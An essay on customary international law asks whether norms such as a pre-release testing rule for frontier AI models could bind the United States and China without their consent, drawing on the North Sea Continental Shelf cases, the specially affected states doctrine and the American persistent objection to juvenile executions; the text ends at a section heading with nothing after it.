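# Can Binding AI Norms Form Without the States That Build the Most Capable Systems?

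## How a rule can bind a state that never agreed to it

International law rests mostly on consent. States take on duties by joining treaties, and no world legislature can impose duties on a state that declines to join. The large exception is customary international law, or custom, which is unwritten law that binds all states because states generally follow a practice and accept it as law. Custom protected ambassadors from arrest for centuries before any general treaty did.

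The exception matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because the states that host the developers of the most capable systems are often not the ones that write the rules. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings, reports that South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea. It concludes that no middle power can match the United States or China across all the layers of AI, and that Europe has relied far too heavily on regulation while building too little capability of its own. If the United States and China stay out of a code or treaty that others write, custom is the main route in general international law by which its rules could still bind them.

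### Where a treaty stops

Under article 34 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a "third state", meaning a state outside the treaty, without its consent. For obligations, article 35 requires the third state to accept them expressly and in writing. If a hundred states concluded a treaty that capped the computing power used to train AI models, a state outside it could train above the cap without breaching the treaty. The same would be true if a hundred and fifty states had joined.

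Under Article 38 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, nothing in the preceding articles stops a treaty rule from binding a third state "as a customary rule of international law". That state would then owe the duty under custom, and the treaty would matter to it only as a written record of the rule.

A state can stay free of a treaty by ignoring it, but if it ignores a custom that is still forming, it may end up bound, because its silence can count as acceptance.

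### The two elements of custom

The statute of the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, describes custom as evidence of "a general practice accepted as law". The most useful guide to applying those words is *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers whose task is to codify and develop international law. The sixteen conclusions are not themselves binding. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2019), adopted in December 2018, "takes note" of them, brings them to the attention of states and anyone else who may have to identify custom, and encourages their wide circulation.

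Under conclusion 2, a rule of custom needs both state practice, which is what states do, say officially or refrain from doing, and *opinio juris*, the conviction that the law requires or permits the practice. Anyone who asserts the rule has to find evidence for each separately. Without *opinio juris* a practice is only usage, and the Commission calls conviction without practice "mere aspiration".

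The International Law Commission's Conclusion 8 requires practice to be "sufficiently widespread and representative, as well as consistent". Laws, court decisions, diplomatic protests, military deployments and deliberate restraint can all qualify. Under the Commission's commentary, companies' conduct does not count, so an AI developer's safety policy contributes nothing unless governments endorse it or react to it. Practice also counts only if other states know of it, which excludes a military programme while it remains secret.

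The Commission does not specify how many states must follow a practice before it becomes a binding rule. Not every state has to take part, but the participants should include states that had a chance to apply the rule. Among these should be the "specially affected" states, those most involved in the activity or most likely to be concerned by the rule. States also don't have to follow the rule perfectly. The International Court of Justice treats departures from an established rule as breaches of it, and a state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule.

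How much state practice a customary rule requires is still open to argument. *Identification of customary international law* (2018), the International Law Commission's compilation of governments' views on its draft, records a complaint from the United States that the word "sufficiently" leaves this question unanswered. The United States wanted the conclusion itself to require "extensive and virtually uniform" practice, a phrase from the Court's own case law. The Commission kept its softer wording in the conclusion and quoted the stricter phrase in the commentary. A government that expects other states to write rules for an industry it leads has an obvious interest in the stricter version.

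Acceptance as law, the subject of conclusions 9 and 10, concerns why states act as they do. The International Law Commission gives the red carpet as an example of a practice without it: governments regularly roll one out for visiting heads of state, but nobody thinks the law obliges them to. Similarly, if every government tested powerful AI models before release because voters liked it, the practice would only be a habit. The clearest evidence of acceptance as law would be a government's express public statement that international law required the tests.

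Not every state has to share the conviction that a practice is legally required. The Commission asks for "broad and representative acceptance, together with no or little objection". A state's silence can count toward that acceptance if the practice called for a reaction, usually because it affected the state's interests, and if the state knew of the practice and had time to respond. The leading AI states can therefore protect themselves easily by saying, early and in public, that they see no legal duty.

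A prohibition on a new technology can be hard to establish because the practice that supports it consists of states not doing something, and states refrain for many reasons. A government without an autonomous weapon may think such weapons unlawful, or it may lack the money or the engineers to build one. Claims about prohibitions therefore tend to depend on whether states treat their restraint as a legal duty.

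Customary law can form quickly. The International Law Commission says some time must pass for a general practice to emerge, so custom cannot be "instant", a possibility the jurist Bin Cheng raised in a 1965 article on UN resolutions about outer space. But the Commission sets no minimum, and a short period can be enough if the practice is there. A norm on AI could therefore become binding custom within a few years, provided that states, including those with something to lose, had acted on it as law in the meantime.

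### What treaties and resolutions can add

A written text can meet custom in three ways, which conclusion 11 distinguishes by when the customary rule came into being.

- A treaty codifies custom when it writes down a rule that already bound states. Non-parties owed the duty before the treaty and go on owing it.
- A treaty crystallises custom when the rule was still emerging, and the drafting gave it a definite form around which practice and acceptance then settled.
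- A treaty generates custom when its rule was new, and states later came to follow it generally and to regard it as law for everyone.

Each claim needs proof from practice outside the text. Codification is the easiest to show, but it does little for a rule written specifically for AI, since there is seldom an older practice to write down. Most AI proposals would have to rely on generation, and the International Law Commission warns against assuming too readily that it has happened.

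Custom is hard to prove partly because a state that complies with a treaty it has joined may simply be honouring the treaty, so its compliance does not show that it believes in a general duty. As more states join, their dealings with one another prove less. Conduct that the treaty cannot explain is particularly useful as evidence, which means how parties treat non-parties and how non-parties behave. If the United States and China stayed out of a treaty on frontier AI but followed its rules, and offered no other explanation, that would be the most telling evidence of custom and would count for much more than another thirty ratifications.

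Conclusion 12 covers resolutions of the UN General Assembly and declarations from intergovernmental conferences. They cannot create custom, even in a long series. They can be evidence of what states accept as law, particularly when the text purports to declare existing law, and they can provide a model that states then follow in practice. The exact wording matters, as do the debates and governments' explanations of their votes. Resolutions that attract negative votes or abstentions are unlikely to reflect custom, and a provision is not evidence of a rule if state practice is absent or contradicts it.

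Governments disagree about how much weight General Assembly resolutions should carry. In its comments to the International Law Commission, New Zealand cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and argued that clear, widely supported declarations can be compelling evidence that states accept a rule. The United States urged scepticism, noting that the Assembly had adopted 329 resolutions in a single session, many with minimal debate, and that states often vote for political reasons without any legal analysis. This is a fair description of UN voting, but it also serves the interests of a state that may later want to discount a resolution it allowed to pass.

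### A rule that passes: diplomatic immunity

The rule that a host state may not arrest foreign diplomats and must protect their embassies clearly passes the test. The practice behind it is both widespread and consistent. The legal scholar Eileen Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, an introductory note written for the UN, traces the protection of envoys back to the ancient Greek cities and the states of ancient India. In the sixteenth century, rulers came to spare even ambassadors they suspected of plotting against them. From Grotius in 1625 onwards, jurists described the rules in detail as custom. By 1961, when 81 states met in Vienna to write a convention, the central rules had been stable for more than 200 years.

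The evidence that a state accepts a rule as law is clearest where the state broke the rule. On 4 November 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran and took its staff hostage, and Iran's government soon endorsed the seizure. In *Diplomatic and Consular Staff* (1980), the International Court of Justice recounted how the same government had responded to an earlier attack on the embassy in February 1979. It had sent Revolutionary Guards to free the ambassador, and the prime minister had then written to express deep regret and offer compensation. The offer of compensation suggests that the government saw protecting the embassy as a legal duty rather than a courtesy.

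Iran did not deny the rule after November either. It stayed away from the hearings, and its foreign minister wrote that the hostages were a "marginal and secondary aspect" of a longer quarrel with the United States. In a decree, Ayatollah Khomeini asserted that people who had plotted inside the embassy did not enjoy diplomatic respect, which implies that other diplomats do. The judges replied that diplomatic law already lets a host state respond to spying by expelling the diplomat or breaking off relations.

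Iran and the United States were both parties to the 1961 convention, so the treaty alone would have settled the case. The International Court of Justice nonetheless held that Iran's duties were "not merely contractual" and also existed under general international law, and it found by thirteen votes to two that Iran had violated both. For the general rule, the court relied on the rule's age and its observance by "nations of all creeds and cultures", without surveying practice state by state. A state outside the convention would have been bound only by the general rule.

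Some of the convention's rules did not reflect existing custom. Under older custom, a host state that suspected a diplomatic bag could challenge the courier, and the sending state then had to take the bag back unopened or let officials inspect it. The convention made new law in 1961 by forbidding the host to open or detain the bag at all, and a state that stayed out could have kept to the old rule. Whether a treaty rule reflects custom can therefore differ from article to article. Few governments now have reason to consider the question, because the United Nations' depositary record, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, lists 193 parties.

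Diplomatic immunity had an advantage that AI norms lack. Every state both sends and receives diplomats, so a government that mistreats foreign envoys puts its own at risk. Denza credits much of the Vienna Convention's success to this reciprocity, but she notes that it failed for embassy radio transmitters, which only technologically advanced states operated in 1961. In committee, the other delegations outvoted all the major states to require the host's consent and compliance with its laws. In the final session they kept the consent requirement but dropped the words on compliance, which might have implied a right to inspect. They had the votes to keep both, but they wanted a text that governments would ratify. Negotiations on AI resemble the dispute over transmitters more than the rest of the conference.

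### Three possible outcomes

When some states promote a rule and others stay out, the law can end up in one of three positions.

1. The rule binds everyone. Practice is general, acceptance is broad and objections are few. A state that said nothing owes the same duty as the states that campaigned for the rule. Diplomatic immunity is in this position.
2. The rule binds everyone but the objector. Custom has formed, but a state that objected openly while it was forming, and has kept objecting, remains exempt as a "persistent objector". An objection that comes after the rule has formed is too late.
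3. The rule binds only those who signed. No custom has formed, and the treaty holds its parties and nobody else. If the text is a declaration that its authors never meant as law, it does not legally bind even them.

The second and third positions differ considerably, although they can look alike from Washington or Beijing because the leading AI state owes nothing in either. A persistent objector is exempt from a rule that binds every other state, including those that never signed anything, and the International Law Commission notes that the exemption lapses as soon as the state abandons its objection. If no custom has formed, there is no customary rule to bind any state.

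The Commission says that a rule does not form at all if "a significant number of States" object, but it does not say how many that is. Two objectors among more than 190 states would seem to be too few, but if most of the activity takes place in those two states, their absence may leave the practice unrepresentative, and their objections would then block the rule for everyone.

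## The North Sea boundary case and the states whose practice counts most

The argument that some states' practice counts more than others' comes from a dispute over the North Sea seabed. If every state's practice counted equally, two objectors out of more than 190 states would be easy to discount.

In the 1960s West Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands had to fix boundaries on the continental shelf, the shallow seabed that extends from the land and whose resources only the coastal state may exploit. They agreed on the stretches nearest the shore in 1964 and 1965, but not on how to extend them farther out to sea. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted equidistance, a method in which every point on the boundary is equally far from the nearest points of the two coasts. Competent mapmakers using this method will draw practically the same line.

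The equidistance method put Germany at a disadvantage because its coast lies between those of Denmark and the Netherlands and bends inwards at nearly a right angle. Equidistance lines bend towards the hollow of such a coast, so Germany's lines with its two neighbours would have met fairly close to shore, leaving it only a triangle of seabed. In March 1966 Denmark and the Netherlands divided the area beyond the triangle's tip between themselves. Germany replied that their agreement had no effect on its own boundaries, and the three governments went to court.

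### A treaty that Germany had signed but not ratified

Under article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf, adjacent states that could not agree on their boundary were to use equidistance unless "special circumstances" justified another line. Denmark and the Netherlands had ratified the convention, but Germany had only signed it. In the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), the two neighbours therefore had to show that the rule bound Germany in some other way.

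Denmark and the Netherlands argued that Germany had accepted the equidistance rule by its conduct. Germany had signed the convention without a reservation to article 6, had once announced that it would ratify, and had cited parts of the convention when it claimed its own shelf. The judges answered that a state that wants to join a treaty can ratify it, and that only a very definite and consistent course of conduct could have the same effect. They thought that, at most, Germany had not opposed equidistance before it understood what the method would do in the North Sea. A government that signs an AI treaty, speaks well of it and never ratifies it could make much the same defence.

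Denmark and the Netherlands also argued that equidistance had become customary law by the time states adopted the convention. But the International Law Commission, which drafted article 6, had proposed the method hesitantly and partly as an experiment. The convention also let states join while opting out of article 6, but not out of the articles on a coastal state's basic rights over its shelf. The International Court of Justice inferred that the negotiators had not regarded equidistance as a rule binding all states.

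The Court introduced its phrase when it rejected the remaining claim, that the treaty had generated customary law in the decade since 1958.

### Paragraphs 73 and 74

The International Court of Justice said in paragraph 73 of its judgment that a treaty rule might become general law quickly if participation in the treaty was "very widespread and representative" and included the "States whose interests were specially affected". Thirty-nine states had joined the convention. The Court called that number respectable but hardly sufficient, even after allowing for landlocked states with no reason to join.

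Paragraph 74 concerns what states do after a treaty exists. The convention had been in force for less than five years when the Court ruled, and for less than three when the case began. The Court did not treat the short time as enough by itself to rule out a customary rule. But it required state practice within that time, "including that of States whose interests are specially affected", to be "extensive and virtually uniform" and to show a general recognition that the law required it.

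Denmark and the Netherlands cited some fifteen boundaries that followed equidistance, but this practice fell well short of what the Court required. More than half the states concerned were parties to the convention or soon became parties, so they were presumably applying the treaty. The Court saw "not a shred of evidence" that the others felt any legal compulsion, and the method's convenience was reason enough to use it. Nearly all the lines also ran between states that faced each other across water, whereas Germany and its neighbours lay side by side on one coast. The judges divided eleven to six, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. The majority also refused to award Germany a share of the seabed in proportion to its coastline. The three governments had to negotiate in good faith towards an equitable boundary.

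The phrase about specially affected states mainly limits when custom can form. If those states hold back, a rule may not become custom even when many others follow it consistently, and every non-party then stays free of it, including those with no stake in the matter. A persistent objector, by contrast, frees only itself. *The Specially-Affecting States Doctrine* (Yeini, 2018) describes the practice of specially affected states as necessary but not sufficient for a new rule. Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond Headcounts*, a commentary on the law of war, describes the result as "no veto, but no crystallization either" when several of these states openly hold the contrary legal view.

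Nobody has settled how many specially affected states it takes, and the 1969 judges did not list the ones they had in mind. A dissenting judge, Manfred Lachs, tried to count. Of the 130 states then in existence, 26 were landlocked, which leaves 104 with a coast. Heller (2018), in *Specially-Affected States and the Formation of Custom*, points out that seven of the states that had ratified were also landlocked, which leaves 32, or 31 per cent of the coastal states. Heller estimates that 46 per cent of the specially affected states had ratified, which implies a narrower group of about 70. This share is higher only because the group is smaller, since the number of ratifications is the same.

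The phrase "specially affected" probably did not decide the case in 1969, since the Court found too few parties, too little practice and no sign that states believed they were legally bound, whichever states it counted. Governments and scholars have since relied on the phrase a good deal.

### Power or exposure

The United States has used the phrase more than any other state. In 2005 the International Committee of the Red Cross published a study of customary humanitarian law, the unwritten rules on the conduct of war. The State Department's legal adviser and the Pentagon's general counsel replied two years later in *A US government response to the International Committee of the Red Cross* (Bellinger and Haynes, 2007). They objected that the study gave states with little history of armed conflict the same weight as states with more experience of it, or with better opportunities to develop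 "a carefully considered military doctrine". The United States had already claimed special weight for nuclear-armed states in 1995.

This view can be defended on grounds other than the power of the states it favors. States that engage heavily in an activity would bear most of the burden of a new rule, and the international lawyer Sienho Yee argues that their concerns deserve special consideration for that reason, while adding that a state need not be big or powerful to qualify. Custom is also supposed to describe how states behave, and a rule that the main actors reject will do that poorly.

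Extending this reasoning from coasts to armies is harder to defend. An American Bar Association report of 2004 argued that coastal states matter most to the law of maritime boundaries, and that states with forces experienced in armed conflict therefore matter most to the law of war. But a coastal state can make maritime claims and also faces its neighbours' claims, so a boundary rule affects it in both ways. In a war, a state can be bombed and occupied without having an experienced army. The Pentagon's own *Law of War Manual* accepts that occupied states may sometimes count as specially affected.

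According to Louise Doswald-Beck, who co-edited the study, the Red Cross had considered giving extra weight to states that are often at war, the United States in particular, but its experts generally opposed this. Instead, it identified the specially affected states separately for each rule. For blinding laser weapons, they include states developing the weapons. For humanitarian relief, they include the states whose people need aid as well as the states that often provide it.

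The International Law Commission's final position on specially affected states was closer to that of the Red Cross than to that of the United States. Michael Wood, who led the Commission's work on custom, included the concept in his draft conclusions in 2014. Another member, Dire Tladi, objected that it was too narrow even for the seabed, because a coastal state that extends its shelf shrinks the deep seabed beyond national jurisdiction, so states without a shelf lose something too. Wood moved the term from the conclusions to the commentary, and the United States complained that the final text should recognise it. In a later debate, according to the United Nations record, one member who had listened carefully to Tladi still did not find the concept "particularly problematic". The Commission kept it in the commentary, warning that it does not refer to "the relative power of States".

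Sulaiman (2025), in *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation*, reports that China would include any state with "concrete influence" on the formation of a rule, whatever its size, while the United States wanted only the practice of participating states to count. The Chinese formula is more inclusive, as Sulaiman says. But both leading AI states would qualify under either formula, and a state with no AI industry might struggle to prove concrete influence.

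Heller offers the most developed alternative. A state can be specially affected either because it engages in an activity or because the activity affects it. Turkey qualifies in both ways. It processes large numbers of refugees, which gives its practice weight in refugee law, and the arrival of people fleeing wars gives it a particular stake in how others fight them. Heller treats all qualifying states as equals and requires the support of only a bare majority of them, so no single great power could block a rule. In *New Essay* (2017), an Opinio Juris post about the article, Heller called the American approach "fatally flawed" and predicted that a coherent doctrine would give the Global South, broadly the poorer states of Africa, Asia and Latin America, a power over custom that the United States "would never find acceptable".

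Yeini's title replaces "affected" with "affecting" to make a related criticism. In the law of war, the states that lawyers call specially affected tend to be those whose actions affect others. In *War-Algorithm Accountability*, their work on autonomous weapons, Lewis, Blum and Modirzadeh (2016) also noticed that commentators look at which states possess a weapon and neglect the places where armies may use it.

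Chimni is more pessimistic in *Customary International Law* (2018), tying the growth of custom since the nineteenth century to the expansion of European capitalism. Chimni sees the persistent-objector rule as a technique that keeps poorer states from turning custom against powerful ones and, by Sulaiman's account, sees the doctrine of specially affected states the same way. Records of third-world states' practice are also often unavailable, so lawyers looking for custom find mostly what Western governments have done.

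Sulaiman answers that the judges introduced this doctrine themselves in 1969, without any party arguing for it, and that they were testing a claim that a rule had formed quickly, not ranking states by strength. Five years later, Judge de Castro singled out Iceland in a fisheries case because its economy depended almost entirely on fishing. More recently, the African Union has argued before the International Court of Justice that the doctrine covers former colonies, and Pakistan has argued that it covers states vulnerable to climate change. Both are interested parties, and the Court has not adopted either argument as a definition. The better reasons favor the exposure reading, but no judgment has adopted it yet.

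### A testing rule for frontier models

Suppose a few dozen states adopt a treaty under which no government may let a developer in its territory release a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems of its time) until an independent body has tested it. The United States and China do not join.

If the specially affected states are those that engage in the activity, they are the states that host frontier developers. These are the United States and China, and perhaps South Korea or another state at the margin. If the United States and China both decline to accept a rule, it does not form for any state, however many others legislate. If only one declines, the answer is unclear, because that state is a lone objector but also half of the specially affected group.

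Under this reading, law can also form quickly. The International Law Association, a private body of international lawyers, holds that a rule does not need a majority of states to take part if all the specially affected states do. The Red Cross agrees, provided that the other states at least acquiesce. If Washington and Beijing both required independent tests and both declared that international law obliged them to, they could set a testing standard for everyone, quite possibly one that suited their own companies.

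Under the exposure reading, the states that bear the consequences also count, but their claims are stronger for some of the three most obvious harms than for others.

- Cyberattacks give the best one. If criminals use an untested model to shut down a country's hospitals, the damage is concrete and falls on an identifiable state. But almost every state suffers cyberattacks, so the claimant would have to show unusual exposure. The harm also passes through criminals whom the host state did not send, which makes it indirect, and Heller leaves workable guidelines on indirect effects to later research.
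- Job losses look promising by analogy with Iceland. A state that earned most of its export income from call centres could say that AI threatens its whole economy. The trouble is that a safety test does not protect those jobs. A model can pass every test and still replace the workers, so the state is specially affected by the technology but hardly by this rule.
- Dependence cuts both ways. A government that runs its tax office and its clinics on a foreign model wants that model to be reliable, but it also wants the next version on time. It has a strong interest in the rule, and it may well oppose it.

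In Heller's analysis, no state is specially affected by blinding lasers on the basis of their effects, because no army has used them in combat. By that standard, a country that fears a catastrophe from an untested AI model would not qualify until something had happened to it. In 2014 the Netherlands proposed a wider standard, which would include states that lack a modern weapon but risk facing an opponent who has it. Advocates of AI testing need something like the Dutch standard, because testing is meant to happen before any harm occurs.

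If thirty exposed states qualify alongside the two hosts, seventeen of the thirty-two would be enough under Heller's majority rule, and the United States and China could not block the rule by themselves. They could still claim exemption as persistent objectors. Counting exposed states might therefore produce a testing rule that binds everyone except the two states it was meant to constrain. The rule would still be useful because it would bind the next country to host a frontier developer, as well as either of the two if it failed to object in time.

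Frontier AI may also affect every state so heavily that none is specially affected, as with diplomatic law. Two dissenting judges thought the same of nuclear weapons in 1996, because they considered the consequences of use rather than ownership. Neither the states that host AI developers nor the exposed states would then carry extra weight, and the test would be whether practice was widespread and representative. Practice that included neither of the two main host states could still fail that test.

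Neither Lewis and colleagues nor Sulaiman discusses the release of frontier models. Lewis and colleagues write about war. Sulaiman's brief remarks on AI concern states in the Global South that copy AI laws from the North without asking how those laws suit their own societies. Sulaiman wants such states to write their own laws, partly because otherwise their practice will not count as widespread.

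### Can a state with no developer practise restraint?

Adding exposed states to the list leaves a more basic difficulty. The practice behind a testing rule consists of holding back untested models. A state with no frontier developer has none to hold back, so its perfect record is not evidence for the rule. In 1969, the International Court of Justice relied on the 1927 *Lotus* judgment for the requirement that restraint come from a sense of duty. The jurist Harry Post makes the related point that the practice of the few states able to produce sophisticated weapons may be enough for a rule on those weapons, while a rule on chemical weapons requires the practice of many more states.

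The difficulty is real, but it rests on a narrow idea of practice. Laws and diplomatic protests also count as practice, and the International Law Commission ranks no form above another. The United States agreed in 2014 that verbal acts count. A government with no AI laboratories can ban untested models from its market, refuse to buy them for its ministries, or forbid foreign developers to run them in data centres on its territory. Each of these measures is an action by the state, and each can require it to give something up.

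Nobody disputes that a state may keep a dangerous product out of its own market, so a ban on deployment supports the proposition that states may exclude untested models. It does not show that the United States must stop an American company from releasing one at home. To support that claim, the government imposing the ban would have to explain it as a response to a breach of international law by the host state. A purchasing rule that a government's own ministers justify by value for money adds no support because, like the red carpet, it does not reflect a sense of legal obligation.

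Governments can also make rules for an activity before it exists, and the continental shelf is the best precedent. Coastal states claimed exclusive rights over their shelves, and others acquiesced, for some years before anyone could mine there beyond territorial waters. The exclusive economic zone, the wider belt of sea in which a coastal state controls fishing and other resources, also began despite initial opposition from the major maritime powers. So customary law can form without technical capacity or the early support of the strongest states.

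The precedent is weaker for AI, though. Those governments were claiming resources off their own coasts, and other states had to respond or lose access to them. An AI testing statute in a country without laboratories takes nothing from anyone, so foreign ministries can ignore it without conceding anything. A sceptical court could also discount it because the government gave up nothing by passing it. The statute would carry more weight once a developer arrived and the government enforced it.

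Protest reaches the hosts more directly. A state that traced an attack to an untested model could send the host government a formal note alleging a breach of the duty to test. In the 1974 fisheries case Judge Petrén, dissenting, thought that constant protests from the states whose fishing was under threat were enough to stop a rule allowing wider fishing zones. Establishing a prohibition through protests is harder, because a lot depends on the reply. A host government that expresses regret, or insists that its tests were adequate, treats the duty as real, much as Iran's government did when it offered compensation in 1979. If the host denies that the duty exists, the exchange becomes evidence of disagreement. If it does not answer, its silence can count against it.

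## Juvenile executions in the United States and the persistent objector rule

The United States tried for years to secure a persistent objector exemption for executing people for crimes they committed before turning eighteen, a practice nearly every other state had given up.

### Where the rule comes from

Under conclusion 15 of the International Law Commission (2018), a state is exempt from a customary rule only if it objected while the rule was forming, expressed the objection clearly, made it known to other states and maintained it persistently. According to the commentary, the state must prove its exemption. The conclusion's final paragraph leaves open how the exemption applies to peremptory norms (*jus cogens*), the few rules of general international law from which no state may depart. The American case depended on that question.

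Lawyers trace the exemption to two judgments of the International Court of Justice. In 1949 the Peruvian politician Víctor Raúl Haya de la Torre took refuge in Colombia's embassy in Lima after a failed rebellion. Colombia claimed that a Latin American custom let the state granting asylum decide for itself whether his offence was political. In the *Asylum* case (1950) the judges found that Colombia had not proved the custom. They added that even if the custom existed, Colombia could not invoke it against Peru, which had repudiated it by not ratifying two conventions on asylum.

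The *Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries* case followed in 1951. Britain objected to the lines from which Norway measured its fishing zone, arguing that a line across the mouth of a bay could not be longer than ten miles. The judges held that the ten-mile limit was not a general rule. They added that, in any event, it would appear not to apply to Norway, which had always opposed attempts to apply it to the Norwegian coast.

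Neither outcome depended on the exemption, since the judges had already found no rule to be exempt from. Wood (2015), in *Third report on identification of customary international law*, also records a doubt about whether Peru needed an exemption in *Asylum*, because a regional custom binds only the states that have accepted it. Peru's conduct would hardly be enough to qualify as persistent objection today either. Wood quotes the jurist James Crawford, who wrote that failing to ratify a treaty does not make a state a persistent objector.

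Elias points out in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law* that both sides of the debate have used the same judgments. Supporters cite what the judges said about Norway, and sceptics reply that those remarks did not decide the case. Sceptics cite the North Sea judgment because the Court asked whether equidistance had become custom even though Germany opposed it, which implies that Germany's opposition alone would not have exempted it from the rule. Supporters can likewise reply that the point was hypothetical because the rule had not formed.

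### Does the rule exist?

The sceptics' main evidence is that states seldom use the rule. The American jurist Anthony D'Amato wrote in 2014 that it "has never been invoked in state practice". Patrick Dumberry's 2010 article is called "Incoherent and Ineffective". Several members of the International Law Commission also doubted the rule, and some preferred to call it a "theory".

Green, in *The Persistent Objector Rule in the Work of the International Law Commission*, calls D'Amato's claim "patently, demonstrably wrong". After studying the rule for six years, Green concludes that states have invoked it often enough to establish that it exists, and that they have done so more this century, though still not very often. Wood's report gives some examples. In 1982 Turkey told the UN conference on the law of the sea that it was a persistent objector to a twelve-mile territorial sea, and that nobody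 could claim that limit against it in semi-enclosed seas. In 2011 a judge of Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal would have accepted, if the court had needed to decide the point, that China was a persistent objector to restrictive immunity, the doctrine that lets courts hear commercial claims against foreign states.

Governments seem comfortable with the persistent objector rule. None of those that sent submissions to the International Law Commission objected to including it, and Switzerland endorsed the rule while noting that it had never relied on it. In its 2007 reply to the Red Cross study of humanitarian law, the United States said it considered the rule valid.

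Wood also takes an argument from the jurist Michael Akehurst about how custom works. If one dissenting state could stop a rule from forming, hardly any new rules would form. If a majority could bind dissenters, custom would become a voting system with no agreed majority size or vote weights. Exempting the dissenter avoids both problems.

Green is more persuasive on whether the rule exists, but the sceptics have a point about how long exemptions last. The states that opposed the twelve-mile territorial sea eventually gave up their objections as part of a wider settlement on the law of the sea. Japan resisted the exclusive fishing zones that other Pacific states claimed from the 1960s onwards, and for a time it negotiated agreements that were deliberately vague about whether the zones were legal, but it later accepted the zones. Elias reads this as consistent with the rule, since Japan was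 not bound until it stopped objecting. Japan's experience also suggests that an objector with few allies may find it hard to keep its exemption.

### Five ways to lose the exemption

Green breaks the rule down into five requirements, and a state has to meet all of them.

1. The state must object openly. It fails if its officials voice doubts only among themselves, or if it simply acts against the rule without saying that it rejects it. Words without deeds are enough, however, so a state does not have to do the thing it claims a right to do.
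2. It must object persistently. A single protest, or a few isolated ones, will not do. How many it takes depends on the circumstances. The International Law Commission expects a state to repeat itself whenever silence could reasonably suggest that it has given up, but not on every occasion. According to the United Nations record of the 2018 debate, the Commission's Chinese member, Huang Huikang, wanted the commentary to be clearer that a state need not repeat an unequivocal and timely objection.
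3. It must object consistently. A state can protest every year and still fail if it endorses the rule once in between. Green finds that one explicit statement accepting the rule appears to be fatal, and cites Turkey's position on anti-personnel landmines. Silence can also count as a contradiction if other states would have expected a protest.
4. It must object in time. A state fails if its first objection comes after the rule has formed.
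5. It must keep objecting once the rule exists. Mauritania lost its exemption this way when it abandoned its position on female genital mutilation.

The fifth requirement distinguishes the exemption from a treaty reservation, which a state normally makes once, when it joins the treaty. A persistent objector must maintain its objection for as long as it wants the exemption, including through changes of government.

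### The American objection

In 1987 the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, a body of the Organization of American States, considered the cases of James Terry Roach and Jay Pinkerton, whom South Carolina and Texas had executed for crimes they committed at seventeen. The United States accepted that international law forbade the execution of children but denied that states had agreed on the age at which childhood ends. The Commission agreed that no customary rule yet set the age at eighteen, though it thought one was emerging. So the United States was objecting while the rule was still forming, as the persistent objector doctrine requires.

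The United States objected again in 1992, when it joined the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but reserved the right to execute people for crimes committed before they turned eighteen, which the covenant forbids. It did not withdraw the reservation, even though eleven European states declared it invalid and the UN Human Rights Committee recommended withdrawal in 1995.

The next case concerned Michael Domingues, whom Nevada had sentenced to death for two killings he committed in 1993, when he was sixteen. The US government's lawyers urged the Supreme Court not to hear his appeal, arguing in part that the United States had persistently objected to the alleged international duty. The Court declined to hear it in 1999.

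Domingues then took his case to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights. Its *Report Nº 62/02* (2002) describes how far the law had moved since 1987. The UN had adopted the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which bans death sentences for crimes committed under eighteen. The convention had 191 parties, and only the United States and Somalia had not joined. Another 64 states had joined the covenant, for a total of 147, and among them only the United States had reserved the right to execute juvenile offenders.

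The US government did not answer the petition until October 2001, sixteen months after it received notice. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights had already reached its preliminary decision by then, but it summarised the American arguments and replied to them in *Proceedings Subsequent to Report 116/01*. The United States denied that any customary ban existed, arguing that many states ratify treaties without carrying them out, and that those that had stopped executing juveniles might have done so out of fairness, courtesy or morality. It also argued that a ban would not bind it anyway, because it had consistently asserted its right to execute juveniles through reservations, court briefs and public statements.

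The reply to the first claim was that states had changed their criminal laws to match the treaties, which is hard to explain as courtesy. All but fourteen of the convention's parties had laws conforming to the ban, and between 1994 and 1998 only four states, including the United States, reportedly executed anyone for a crime committed before the age of eighteen.

The second claim failed because the Inter-American Commission concluded that the ban on executing anyone for a crime committed under eighteen had become a peremptory norm. The Commission accepted that a persistent objector is exempt from ordinary custom. But it held that peremptory norms rest on values so fundamental that they bind every state, even one that has objected, and that such a norm can arise despite the dissent of a small number of states. The United States called it "implausible" that a rule that had not even been custom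 in 1987 could be peremptory fifteen years later. The Commission answered that the ban on executing children had already been peremptory in 1987, and that states had since settled on eighteen as the age limit.

This is the weakest step in the reasoning. The United States had accepted a ban on executing children but disputed what counted as a child, so the agreed rule was peremptory partly because it left that question out. The Inter-American Commission also suggested that it might not need separate evidence that states felt legally bound, which would make a peremptory norm easier to prove, in one respect, than an ordinary custom. The report does not assess the American record against requirements like Green's. The United States had a good case on ordinary custom, although in 1955 it had ratified the Fourth Geneva Convention without a reservation to its ban on death sentences for juvenile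 offenders in occupied territory.

The principle that persistent objectors are not exempt from peremptory norms has gained more acceptance than its application to juvenile executions. In the International Law Commission's 2018 debate, the Czech member Pavel Šturma said that allowing persistent objection to peremptory norms would make such norms virtually impossible. The Commission's rapporteur on peremptory norms proposed that year that the exemption should not apply to them. The Commission adopted its conclusions on the subject in May 2022 (International Law Commission, 2023), and they exclude the persistent objector rule. Their annex gives a non-exhaustive list of peremptory norms, which includes the bans on genocide, slavery and torture but not a ban on juvenile executions.

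The finding had no visible effect on American conduct. On 28 May 2002, seven months after the United States received the preliminary decision on Domingues, Texas executed Napoleon Beazley for a crime he committed at seventeen. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights found another breach of a peremptory norm and recommended compensation for Beazley's next of kin.

### How the executions ended

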